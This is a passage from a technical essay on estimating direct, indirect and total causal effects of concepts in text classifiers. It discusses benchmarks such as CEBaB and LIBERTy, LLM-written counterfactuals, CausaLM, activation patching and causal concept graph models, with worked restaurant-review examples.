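Later work on CEBaB often treats its effects as direct without saying that the definition also allows indirect effects. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, describe causal effect estimation as measuring the "direct impact" of one concept with all others held constant. They model the ICaCE as the change in that concept multiplied by a single coefficient. This follows from their assumption that the classifier's output is a linear function of the concepts, but this product is the total effect only if the concept doesn't influence any of the others.

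*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) defines a counterfactual text as one that arose under a counterfactual state of the world. According to Gao and Chen, one version of the method trains a model on human-edited pairs. Given an original review and a marker for the desired change, the model learns to predict the classifier's output for the edited review. If the edits hold the other concepts fixed, the model will therefore learn direct effects, regardless of whether the definition allows those concepts to change. A method that correctly estimated total effects would then do worse on the benchmark.

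The name for the same operation can also vary. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) build a network that represents each concept as a vector and computes its output only from these vectors. They replace one vector with a counterfactual version, keep the others unchanged, and describe the change in output as the counterpart of an indirect effect. Their mediators are the concept vectors, which lie between the input and the output. We would call a similar swap of service a direct effect if the mediator were the verdict on food.

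Rountree and colleagues also train the network so that the concepts' contributions are additive. If this worked perfectly, service and food would no longer interact, and improving or worsening the service would change the score by the same amount. The swap would still leave out any influence of service on the verdict on food.

### Direct effects can change the ranking

Gat and colleagues propose that an explanation method should at least be "order-faithful", meaning that it ranks one concept above another only if the first has a larger causal effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, while methods that use only observed data can fail when a confounder is hidden. The guarantee is useful only if the counterfactuals match the effect we want to rank.

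In the restaurant example, praising the food adds 1.5 stars after bad service and 2.0 after good service, or 1.75 on average. The effect of service measured with edits is 1.3, so food ranks first. But the total effect of service is 2.0, which ranks it above food.

The same could happen with CEBaB's concepts. For simplicity, we assume that the effects of service and food don't interact and that food doesn't influence service. BERT's direct effects are 1.90 for food and 1.42 for service, a gap of 0.48. Service would have the larger total effect if improving it turned a negative verdict on food into a positive one for more than 0.48 / 1.90, or about 25%, of diners. For human ratings, the required share is 0.86 / 1.84, or about 47%. We can't determine the actual share from the edits, because the editors kept the verdict on food fixed.

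LIBERTy, the benchmark whose texts a language model wrote, avoids this problem by recomputing the concepts that depend on the one it changes.

### CausaLM and its control concepts

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, estimate concept effects without writing new texts. They train a second copy of BERT to produce representations of texts that don't reveal the concept of interest, which they call the treated concept. They also choose control concepts that the representations should preserve. The training minimizes

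loss = word prediction + next-sentence prediction + control concept − λ × treated concept

Each term is BERT's error on a task, and λ sets the weight of the last one. The minus sign pushes BERT towards representations that make the treated concept hard to predict. Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on these representations and another on the original ones. The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities, averaged over the test texts. If the probabilities of three classes changed from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect on that text would be 0.6.

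The control concepts are meant to keep CausaLM from removing too much information from BERT. Feder and colleagues tested this on template sentences about people's moods, where they could find the true effect of race by changing the person's name. When race and mood were almost uncorrelated, the true effect was 0.014. CausaLM's estimate was 0.046, while INLP, a method that removes a concept without protecting any others, gave 0.591. They suggest that INLP may overestimate effects because it doesn't preserve the control concepts.

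These tests don't show what happens when the control is a mediator, since a person's gender and race don't influence each other in the sentences. This could easily come up, as in Feder and colleagues' example of a news article, where the politician discussed can influence the adjectives. The politician is a confounder, and so a good control, when we want the effect of the adjectives. But if we want the effect of the politician, the adjectives are mediators, and preserving them removes part of the total effect.

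When Abraham and colleagues tested CausaLM on restaurant reviews, their control was the potential confounder most correlated with the treated concept. But a mediator can be just as strongly correlated with that concept, so the correlation doesn't show that the control is a confounder. A drop in the estimate after adding a control doesn't show this either. In one of Feder and colleagues' experiments, adding a second control reduced the estimated effect of a movie topic from 0.207 to 0.190. They interpret the drop as a sign of confounding, but preserving a mediator could also reduce an estimate.

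We can see the problem by applying an idealized version of CausaLM to the restaurant example, measuring changes in stars instead of probabilities. Suppose BERT preserves the verdict on food but forgets everything else about service. The new classifier would predict the average score for each verdict, which is 4.0 stars with praise and 1.75 without. The average absolute change from the original predictions is

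0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.55

If BERT's representations also lost the verdict on food, the new classifier would predict 3.1 stars for every review, and the average change would be 1.12. Neither figure is directly comparable with the effects of 1.2 or 2.0, because CausaLM compares having information about service with not having it, rather than good service with bad.

The two figures, 0.55 and 1.12, stay the same whether service changes the verdict on food or a manager influences both. If the manager influences both, 0.55 is the better answer, because 1.12 includes the effect of forgetting the food. If service does change the verdict, 0.55 leaves out its influence through food. 1.12 includes that influence but is too large, because it also includes the opinions of diners who would have judged the food the same way whatever the service.

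Feder and colleagues recognize part of this problem in an example where depression influences a doctor's recommendation, and both influence a clinical note. They say their estimate would combine the direct effect of depression with its indirect effect through the recommendation, and that no representation could preserve everything about the recommendation while omitting depression.

Food and service conflict in a similar way. Someone who knew only the verdict on food could guess the verdict on service correctly in 70% of reviews, compared with 50% by chance. A representation that fully preserves the verdict on food therefore can't completely hide the verdict on service. Feder and colleagues recommend checking how well a classifier can still predict each concept from the new representation. This check can detect whether BERT's representation has lost too much or too little information, but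 not whether the control is a confounder or a mediator, because food would predict service with the same 70% accuracy in both cases.

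## Writing counterfactual texts for direct and total effects

Edits like CEBaB's, which change one concept and leave the rest alone, give only direct effects. To measure indirect and total effects, someone has to write reviews in which the verdict on food changes too, and decide when it should. Language models have made these reviews easier to write, but they are less reliable at making that decision.

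### Three rewrites of one review

Suppose a diner writes, "The waiter was rude, and the lobster was bland." We need three rewrites. With the star values from the worked example, they score as follows:

| Change | Text | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | The waiter was rude, and the lobster was bland. | 1.5 |
| Service only | The waiter was friendly, but the lobster was bland. | 2.5 |
| Food only | The waiter was rude, but the lobster was excellent. | 3.0 |
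| Both | The waiter was friendly, and the lobster was excellent. | 4.5 |

Subtracting 1.5 from the other scores gives a direct effect of 1.0 star, an indirect effect of 1.5 and a total effect of 3.0.

These are the effects for a diner whose praise depends on service. If the diner would never praise the food, every rewrite should keep the lobster bland, and only the direct effect remains. We don't know which kind of diner wrote the review, but two thirds of diners who withhold praise after bad service would give it after good service. So for a review like this one, the indirect effect is 1.0 star on average, and the total effect is about 2.3.

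Only the direct rewrite requires no guess about the diner. It still changes "and" to "but" to fit the mixed opinions, and that word might affect a classifier's output.

### A weaker cough

Gat and colleagues tried two of these three tasks on GPT-4, using a message that a patient might send to an online clinic to report a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste. In their causal graph, coughing can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. They treat the weakened taste as a confounder because one disease can cause both it and the cough.

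For the direct effect, they told GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and keep the other two symptoms fixed. Both resulting messages described the throat and the loss of taste in exactly the original words.

For the total effect, Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep only the loss of taste fixed and added that a cough could affect the sore throat. In one message, the throat was still sore and swallowing was painful, "though not severely so". In the other, the patient had only a slight soreness that caused little pain. They say GPT-4 ignored the possible change in the first message, although it did soften the symptom a little. GPT-4 also introduced the sore throat there with "Despite the mildness of the cough", which suggests that something else caused it, and a diagnostic classifier could easily respond to that wording.

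Either outcome is reasonable for a single patient, since a milder cough may or may not leave the throat less sore. Gat and colleagues therefore recommend generating several rewrites and averaging the results.

They didn't try the indirect rewrite, which would keep the severe cough but make the throat only as sore as a milder cough would have left it. This may be harder for a language model because the text it has to write never mentions the milder cough.

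### How often should the mediator change?

Averaging helps only if the mediator changes in the right share of rewrites. For the lobster review, two thirds of the rewrites with good service should praise the food. Suppose a language model writes twelve and praises the food in only three. The average score is then (3 × 4.5 + 9 × 2.5) / 12 = 3.0, and the estimated total effect is 1.5 stars instead of 2.3. More rewrites in the same proportion would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

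Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may get this probability wrong, and suggest reweighting the rewrites. Each one gets a weight equal to the correct share of its kind divided by the actual share:

weight with praise = (2/3) / (1/4) = 8/3

weight without praise = (1/3) / (3/4) = 4/9

weighted average = (3 × 8/3 × 4.5 + 9 × 4/9 × 2.5) / 12 = 3.83

Subtracting 1.5 gives the correct total effect of 2.3.

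The source of the correct share is less obvious. Gat and colleagues propose using the probability of the mediator given the intervention, which is 80% for praise after good service. For the lobster review, this gives 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6 stars, which is too high because a diner who has already withheld praise is less likely than average to give it after good service. For reviews that praised the food despite bad service, the same method gives 4.1 − 3.0 = 1.1 stars instead of the correct 1.5. These errors cancel in the overall average, since 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 2.0. Reweighting by 80% is therefore suitable for estimating an average effect but not for explaining a single prediction.

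Labelled data can't fully solve this. The correct share for the lobster review is two thirds only because, in the worked example, good service never makes anyone like the food less. The percentages alone allow any share from two thirds to 100%, so the total effect for this review could be from 2.3 to 3.0 stars.

If we do know the share, we don't need the language model to make a random choice. We can ask it for one rewrite with praise and one without, and weight their scores by the share. We could also draw the verdict with a random number generator and tell the model which one to write.

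Either is safer than asking the model to praise the food two thirds of the time. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that language models can judge whether data match a stated distribution but struggle to produce unbiased samples from it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists. In those tasks the model is given the target distribution, whereas a model rewriting a review would have to guess how diners behave.

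Gat and colleagues found that averaging ten rewrites worked better than using one, reducing the average error of their simplest prompt on CEBaB from 0.32 to 0.29. But CEBaB's human edits keep the other concepts fixed, so this improvement shows that averaging reduces the influence of wording, not that the model changes mediators at the right rate.

### Changes that nobody asked for

A language model may also change things other than the concept and its consequences. *RATE* (2024) estimates how an attribute such as sentiment affects a reward model, which scores the answers of a language model. Rewriting a text to change its sentiment can also alter its grammar or tone. When a second rewrite restored the original sentiment, the scores still differed from the original ones, which suggests that rewriting had changed something else. The method therefore compares the text after one rewrite with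 the text after two, so that both contain the unintended changes that rewriting introduces.

This works best for direct effects. A rewrite for the total effect may change the verdict on food, as intended, and the second rewrite may not change it back.

Even a perfectly targeted edit changes some words, and that alone can change a classifier's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical bias with this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. They did find clear gender bias with the same approach in a task where models guessed people's occupations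 from their biographies.

In our three rewrites, changing both service and food takes more words than changing service alone, so a classifier that reacts to any rewording could seem to have a larger total effect than direct effect. Random reactions mostly cancel when we average positive and negative changes in stars, but not when we count changed answers. They can also badly distort the explanation of a single review.

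Direct rewrites can also describe unlikely cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a method which changes one concept at a time produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patients. They instead compare real cases that differ in one or two features. This avoids impossible patients, but when two features differ, the comparison no longer isolates the direct effect of either.

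One can also check each rewrite before using it. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, using a language model to relabel every concept after each edit. They reject the edit if the target concept didn't change as intended or if more than one or two others changed, and retry up to five times. They allow some change in other concepts because concepts naturally influence one another.

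That may suit their purpose of mapping how concepts relate inside a model, but it is too loose for measuring effects. A rewrite with better service and better food would pass whether the food changed because the service did or by accident. The check should allow no other concept to change when measuring a direct effect, and no others except the mediators when measuring a total effect.

### How LIBERTy makes its counterfactuals

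LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, leaves the decision about mediators to equations instead of the language model. These are two of the equations for job applicants, with results rounded and kept within the permitted levels:

```
education  = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise
experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise
```

The concepts have numerical codes, such as 0 for women and 1 for men. Toker and colleagues based the equations loosely on US labour statistics and don't claim that the equations describe the real world.

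Suppose a woman's codes for race and age are both 1, and her noise is 0.4 for education and 0.5 for experience. Her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, meaning a bachelor's degree. Her experience is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3, which also rounds to 1, meaning six to ten years.

To find the counterfactual, we change her gender to male and keep both noise values. Education becomes 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, meaning a master's degree. Experience becomes 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, meaning more than ten years. We follow the same procedure for the other concepts.

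GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the new values. It doesn't see the causal graph. It gets the same persona and narrative template as it did for the original statement. Toker and colleagues turn off random sampling, so identical instructions should produce identical text.

They built three datasets in this way, with texts of a little over 300 words on average.

| Dataset | Text | Prediction | Pairs of texts | Example of one concept affecting another |
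|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | Gender affects department |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | Sensitivity to light affects headache |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Three grades of applicant | 998 | Gender affects education |

The text can still change in unintended ways when the noise in the equations is held constant. In one published pair, a male nurse in a psychiatric department becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The change of department is correct, because gender is in the equation for department. But the man trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while the woman trained as a practical nurse from the start, and the equations don't explain this difference. In another pair, raising an applicant's socioeconomic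 status from low to medium also gave her experience of leading teams.

Human annotators rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 on average. They could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements. Changing an applicant's race, for example, may have no effect on the classifier simply because the statement never mentions it.

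### Why did matching do better than rewriting?

Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test explanation methods. Some methods use a language model to edit the original text. Matching methods instead select existing texts that are similar to the original but have the new value of the concept. The best of these measured similarity with a model fine-tuned on the same prediction task as the classifiers.

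This fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.34, where zero is perfect, and an order-faithfulness of 0.74, meaning it ordered pairs of effects correctly about three quarters of the time. Texts edited by Gemini 1.5 Pro had an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49.

Gat and colleagues had found the opposite on CEBaB, where generated texts had errors of 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues argue that language models, like CEBaB's human editors, change a text as little as possible, so CEBaB rewards imitation of human editing. The results on a second benchmark by Gat and colleagues fit this explanation. They had GPT-4 edit tweets to serve as the reference and ChatGPT produce the explanations, and the generated texts again had a lower error than matching, 0.39 against 0.59.

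LIBERTy also counts a correct direct effect as an error, because it always uses the total effect as its reference. In the CV equations, gender affects an applicant's grade only through education and what follows from it, so a classifier that perfectly reproduced the grades would have no direct response to gender. An explanation based on editing only the gender would correctly give an effect of zero, but LIBERTy would count it as wrong whenever the change in education caused by gender altered the grade.

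Toker and colleagues compared four prompts that deal with mediators differently, using the CV data and three fine-tuned classifiers.

| Prompt | Instructions, as printed | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Change the concept and leave everything else alone | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix Confounders | Change the concept and keep the confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | Keep the confounders fixed; the listed mediators may need adjusting | 0.57 | 0.54 |
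| Fix All | All concepts are listed; those linked to the changed one may need adjusting | 0.54 | 0.58 |

They call Mediators and Confounders the best prompt and use it in the main comparison, although Fix All has better averages on both measures. They also describe Fix All as keeping all other concepts fixed, while the printed prompt allows linked concepts to change. If they ran the printed version, the results make sense for a test of total effects, because the prompt that forbids all other changes did worst. If their description is right, a prompt that keeps all other concepts fixed had better averages than Mediators and Confounders, which supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

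But mediators are probably not the main reason generated texts did poorly. Only two of the seven symptoms in the disease data affect another symptom. For the other five, the direct and total effects are the same, yet generated texts did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. One of the matching methods also holds mediators fixed, as a direct edit does, because it looks for texts in which all the other concepts have the same values, yet it had an error of 0.45 and an order-faithfulness of 0.69.

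When the classifier was Llama 3.1, generated texts had an order-faithfulness of 0.10 on the disease data, far worse than random guessing. The edits may have been too small to change many of the predictions, and two estimated effects of zero can't be in the right order. A symptom may come up several times in a 300-word post, and changing one mention might not change the predicted diagnosis. Reading a sample of the edited posts would be a good way to check.

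Fine-tuned matching also had an advantage when the classifier was based on DeBERTa, the same model it used to judge resemblance. Its error was 0.16 for that classifier but 0.48 for GPT-4o. For a classifier unlike the matching model, the error is likely to be closer to 0.48.

Incidental rewording may also have affected LIBERTy's finding that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o often responded weakly to race, gender and age. Toker and colleagues attribute this to deliberate training against bias. But on the nurse interviews, Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including department, which isn't demographic and has a sensitivity of 1.23 in the equations. Such uniform figures look more like a reaction to rewording than a result of training against bias. Comparing each pair with a paraphrase, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would help to distinguish these explanations.

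All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and Gat and colleagues' experiments used the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Newer models may well follow instructions about mediators better. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied newer models, including Gemini 2 Flash and Qwen3, to LIBERTy's disease data, but they didn't repeat the comparison of rewriting with matching. There seems to be no published test of whether late-2026 models would reverse the result.

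### Natural effects from a simulator

A simulator like LIBERTy's could provide a reference for direct and indirect effects too, because it can calculate a mediator's value for the same case both with and without the change. For the nurse who moves from a psychiatric department to intensive care, we would need four interviews:

- The original describes a man in the psychiatric department.
- For the natural direct effect, GPT-4o would write about a woman in the psychiatric department.
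- For the natural indirect effect, it would write about a man in intensive care.
- For the total effect, it would write about a woman in intensive care.

LIBERTy already contains the first and last texts. Adding the other two for all 998 pairs in the CV data would take at most 1,996 new texts.

The same method would give path-specific effects, even with a recanting witness. In the CV data, we could describe the education a man would have had in the text, but calculate experience from the education the woman had. The concept values would be exact, but GPT-4o could still add incidental changes like the nurse's different training. Averaging over several personas and templates would reduce the effect of these changes, unless GPT-4o consistently makes the same ones for one gender.

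Toker and colleagues note that their graphs can be used to estimate direct and indirect effects, but they report only total effects. The closest precedents are for images. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) gives formulas for direct, indirect and total effects. These formulas include the image that would result from keeping the original concepts but changing the mediator, which is a set of hidden variables in the image generator rather than a concept like department. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* does the same with concepts as mediators. In its definition of the indirect effect, the mediators take the values they would have had after the change. It presents these effects as a qualitative aid to debugging.

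Both image models learn from data how concepts produce an image, so the effects computed with them are only as accurate as what they have learned. Nobody appears to have published exact natural effects for a text classifier, even though LIBERTy has all the necessary equations. With the two extra texts, a benchmark could score each method against the kind of effect it estimates, direct or total.

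## Concepts that affect one another inside the model

So far we have mostly discussed how poor service affects what diners write about the food. But text about poor service may also lead the classifier to represent the food as worse than the diner described it. This could happen even if service never affected diners' opinions of the food.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues describe the difference with causal graphs. The graph in Toker and colleagues' benchmark runs from concepts to text to prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' graph runs from text to concepts to prediction, so "food" in it would mean what the model infers about the food rather than the diner's opinion of it.

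### What an edit to service leaves in place

An edit that replaces a rude waiter with a friendly one and leaves every word about food untouched closes the route through the diner's opinion. The route inside the classifier stays open. Suppose the classifier works in two steps:

```
food estimate = praise + 0.2 × service
stars         = 1.5 + 0.7 × service + 1.5 × food estimate
```

Service is 1 if the text describes good service, and praise is 1 if it praises the food; each is 0 otherwise. Testing this classifier with edited reviews would show that good service adds 1.0 star and praise adds 1.5, as in the worked example without its interaction. But 0.3 of that 1.0 star arises because good service raises the food estimate by 0.2.

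As before, better service also adds 0.6 stars by winning more praise for the food. The total effect of 1.6 stars therefore has three parts:

| Route | Stars | If the mediator is the diner's verdict | If the mediator is the classifier's food estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about service → stars | 0.7 | Direct | Direct |
| Words about service → food estimate → stars | 0.3 | Direct | Indirect |
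| Diner's verdict → words about food → food estimate → stars | 0.6 | Indirect | Indirect |

The direct effect of service is 1.0 star when the mediator is the diner's verdict on the food, and 0.7 when it is the classifier's estimate of the food. The other 0.3 passes through that estimate, because the classifier marks down the food when service is bad, even if nobody criticised the food. This matters to a developer, but not to a restaurant owner who wants to know how training the waiters would change the ratings. Marking down the food may be a sensible inference when a review doesn't mention it, but is hard to defend when the review praises it.

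Something like this may be happening in BERT. Its predictions rose by 1.42 stars, more than human ratings did, when Abraham and colleagues' editors changed reviews to describe better service. The edits alone can't confirm this, because they measure only the sum of the effects through the first two routes in the table. We have to look inside the model to separate those effects.

### Swapping one internal value

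A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones, and anyone who has the model can save these numbers or overwrite them. To measure direct and indirect effects, researchers run the network on two versions of a text and save the activations that they want to treat as the mediator. They then run it again with the saved values swapped. If we could locate the food estimate in our invented classifier, four runs on one review would give these results:

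| Text | Food estimate taken from | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter, bland lobster | The same text | 1.5 |
| Friendly waiter, bland lobster | The same text | 2.5 |
| Friendly waiter, bland lobster | The rude-waiter text | 2.2 |
| Rude waiter, bland lobster | The friendly-waiter text | 1.8 |

The natural direct effect is 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 stars, and the natural indirect effect is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3.

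The last two rows would be cross-world quantities for a diner, but for a network they are ordinary computations. The network keeps no state from earlier runs, and researchers can set any combination of text and activations. We therefore don't need to assume cross-world independence.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, which is about 93. For the direct effect, they enter "man" but hold a chosen neuron (a single activation) at its value for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they enter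 "nurse" but set the neuron to its value for "man".

Vig and colleagues also treated attention heads as mediators. Attention heads determine how much the network draws on each earlier word. In sentences where "she" could refer to a nurse or a farmer, they changed "she" to "he" and swapped the heads' attention. In the small version of GPT-2, swapping 10 heads was enough to match the effect of swapping all 144. They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, because the network isn't linear.

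As with diners, whether an effect counts as direct depends on the list of mediators. Vig and colleagues found some of the largest indirect effects among neurons in the embedding, the first set of numbers that the network assigns to a word. If they had restored every neuron in the embedding of "man" to its value for "nurse", they would have changed the word back to "nurse", and the direct effect would have been zero.

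A neuron or a head also isn't a concept like food quality. To find activations that represent food, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict food labels from them. But Vig and colleagues point out that activations can contain information that the network never uses. A probe can also miss some of the information the network uses. Suppose the activations we swap carry only two thirds of the invented classifier's food estimate. We would then measure an indirect effect of 0.2 stars instead of 0.3, and a direct effect of 0.8 instead of 0.7. Errors in food labels had a similar effect.

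### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a case where people can interpret both the starting concept and the intermediate one. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

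To investigate, Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original with more interpretable components. It has 30 million "features", each of which is active in few contexts and often represents a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to trace the features' influence on one another on a given prompt, producing an attribution graph. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". There was also evidence of a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

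They then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that prompt the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features instead, the Texas features hardly changed. Finally, they kept Dallas in the prompt but replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

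The swap is close to a natural indirect effect, since the input stays the same and the mediator moves to a value that another input would have given it. But Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some swaps needed stronger activation than others, especially when the replacement wasn't a US state. They suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, which also differ from the values another input would produce. So the experiments are good evidence that the route through Texas exists, but they don't measure how much of the answer depends on it.

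The corresponding test for a direct effect would put Oakland in the prompt and restore the Texas features. If the model still answered "Sacramento", some information about the city must have reached the answer without passing through those features.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that some agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic, because they hold features in the earlier layers at the values they imposed. They consider the model's output the most important check, and the change from Austin to Sacramento is convincing by that standard.

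The same experiment on a review classifier would test the idea about BERT. We would suppress the features for good service, see whether the features for good food weaken, and then restore the food features to see how much of the 1.42 stars remains.

### Building the arrows into the model

Another approach is to design a model whose concepts affect one another in a known way. The usual starting point is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from the concepts. Its concepts don't affect one another, so if we correct its prediction for service, its prediction for food stays the same.

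*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) adds arrows between the concepts. During training, the model learns to predict each concept, and the label, from the correct values of the others and from information in the image. A table of weights records how strongly each variable depends on each of the others. Training removes weak dependencies and penalises loops, so that the remaining weights form a causal graph. To classify a new image, the model first predicts the concepts that have no causes in the graph, then follows the arrows to predict the other variables. An intervention fixes one concept and cuts the arrows that lead into it, and the model then recomputes everything downstream.

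One example is what the model would have predicted about a face in a celebrity photograph if the person had worn lipstick. In that case, the model also changed its predictions for heavy makeup and attractiveness from no to yes. A bottleneck model would have changed only lipstick and the final label.

With the arrows, the model's accuracy was within two percentage points of an ordinary network's on four datasets. The arrows make corrections more useful. Dominici and colleagues disturbed the celebrity photographs to cause errors and then corrected some of the predicted concepts. After seven corrections, accuracy on the remaining concepts and the label had risen by about 15 percentage points. The bottleneck models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain.

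They also measured what share of one concept's effect on another variable remained after they fixed the concepts in between, which in our terms is the ratio of a controlled direct effect to a total effect. It was zero for their model on every dataset and about 98% for a bottleneck model on the celebrity photographs. Both figures follow largely from the models' designs. In a bottleneck model, each concept has its own arrow to the label, so fixing the other concepts can't block it.

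One can leave a classifier that is already in use unchanged and train a second model to imitate it. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) does this with a causal graph that the analyst supplies. The second model calculates each concept from its causes in the graph and a noise value inferred from the input, and then calculates the classifier's score from the concepts. Moreira and colleagues train the second model to keep the noise values independent, because dependence would suggest a common cause missing from the graph.

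One of their datasets contains online purchases, with fraud as the outcome. In an example explanation, the lack of a good customer history makes several suspicious concepts more likely, and these in turn affect the fraud score. Moreira and colleagues report a "total concept effect" for each concept, but their instructions for calculating it are to change the concept and keep all other concept predictions fixed. That gives a direct effect, which would omit the influence of customer history on the suspicious concepts. If they followed the instructions literally, the numbers beside the graph don't include the indirect effects it shows.

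### Accurate predictions from a wrong graph

The arrows between a model's concepts can be wrong. Dominici and colleagues trained their model on simple pictures of hearts and squares, for which they had written the rules. The table compares those rules with the ones they extracted from the trained model, leaving out the information the model takes from each image.

| Variable | Rule behind the pictures | Rule in the trained model |
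|---|---|---|
| Shape | Not determined by other concepts | A heart if the object is large |
| Size | Large if it is a heart on the right | Not determined by other concepts |
| Colour | Red if it is a heart at the top | Red if it is a heart |
| Label | Positive if large and red | Positive if large and red |

The model reversed the arrow between shape and size and ignored the object's position. Its accuracy was 99.44%. A second version, which used the correct graph already found by a causal discovery algorithm, reached 99.40%, so accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

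In both graphs, only size and colour affect the label directly, but the total effects differ. Size also has an indirect effect in the trained model that it doesn't have in the pictures. If a small blue square is made large, it stays blue under the rules behind the pictures, so the label stays negative. Under the model's rules, a large object is a heart and a heart is red, so the label becomes positive.

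This isn't a defect if we only want to explain the model, and Dominici and colleagues say that their graphs describe the model's reasoning and not the world. They give the example of a model that predicts heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer. An explanation of that model should include the backwards arrow from lung cancer to smoking, but nobody should use it to predict what would happen if a patient's cancer were cured.

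The direction of an arrow between two concepts can be arbitrary. For the celebrity photographs, attractiveness affects lipstick in the version of the model that learned its own graph, but lipstick affects attractiveness in the version with a graph from the discovery algorithm. Their accuracies are 78.2% and 78.4%. Both versions predict that a person is male if the person wears neither lipstick nor heavy makeup, so an intervention on lipstick can change the predicted gender.

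The size of the effects can also depend on how the model is trained. Dominici and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that rewards large causal concept effects. On the hearts and squares, the average effect was 2.5 times as large with this term as without it, while accuracy hardly changed. Such effects therefore describe one trained model, and another model with the same accuracy may have very different ones.

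Imitating a classifier doesn't establish the direction of the arrows between concepts either. Moreira and colleagues measured fidelity, which is 100% minus the average gap between the imitation's score and the classifier's. For a classifier that detects warblers in bird photographs, the simpler version of their method had a fidelity of 94.3%, while an imitation with no arrows between concepts had 93.9%. Since only about one bird in eight is a warbler, a model that always gave a score of zero might well reach 87%. The arrows may be correct, but these figures are little evidence for them. Dominici and colleagues object more broadly that a second model can match a classifier's predictions without sharing its structure.

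### What gets past the named concepts

All these models represent the route from input to output in terms of named concepts. This account is incomplete if information can reach the output without passing through those concepts, or if a concept's internal representation contains information other than the concept it is named for.

Moreira and colleagues' more flexible version, for instance, had a fidelity of 98.8% on the bird photographs. But it adjusts the strength of its arrows for each image, using the classifier's score as one of the inputs, so it can match a score that the concepts don't explain.

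In Dominici and colleagues' model, each concept passes the variables below it a list of numbers computed from the image, rather than just a yes or no. The list has one version for "present" and another for "absent". When they removed up to 90% of the relevant concepts in a test on artificial data, the model's accuracy hardly fell, while an ordinary bottleneck model became less accurate. They present this as a strength, which it is for prediction, but the missing information must still have reached the label, presumably through the lists for the remaining concepts. Their blocking test wouldn't detect this, because it changes a concept's value and not the image. Editing the photograph to add lipstick might also change the lists for other concepts.

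Rountree and colleagues designed their network, CCW-Net, to prevent such problems. Because its output depends only on its concept vectors, the direct effect of the input is zero. The length of each vector represents how strongly its concept is present. An absent concept should have a vector close to zero, which contributes almost nothing to the output.

They also train the network to meet three conditions: absent concepts shouldn't affect the output, the present ones should contribute enough to produce the correct output, and the contributions should be additive. For the first condition, a separate model generates the vector that an absent concept might have had if it were present. The training then penalises any change in output when this vector replaces the original.

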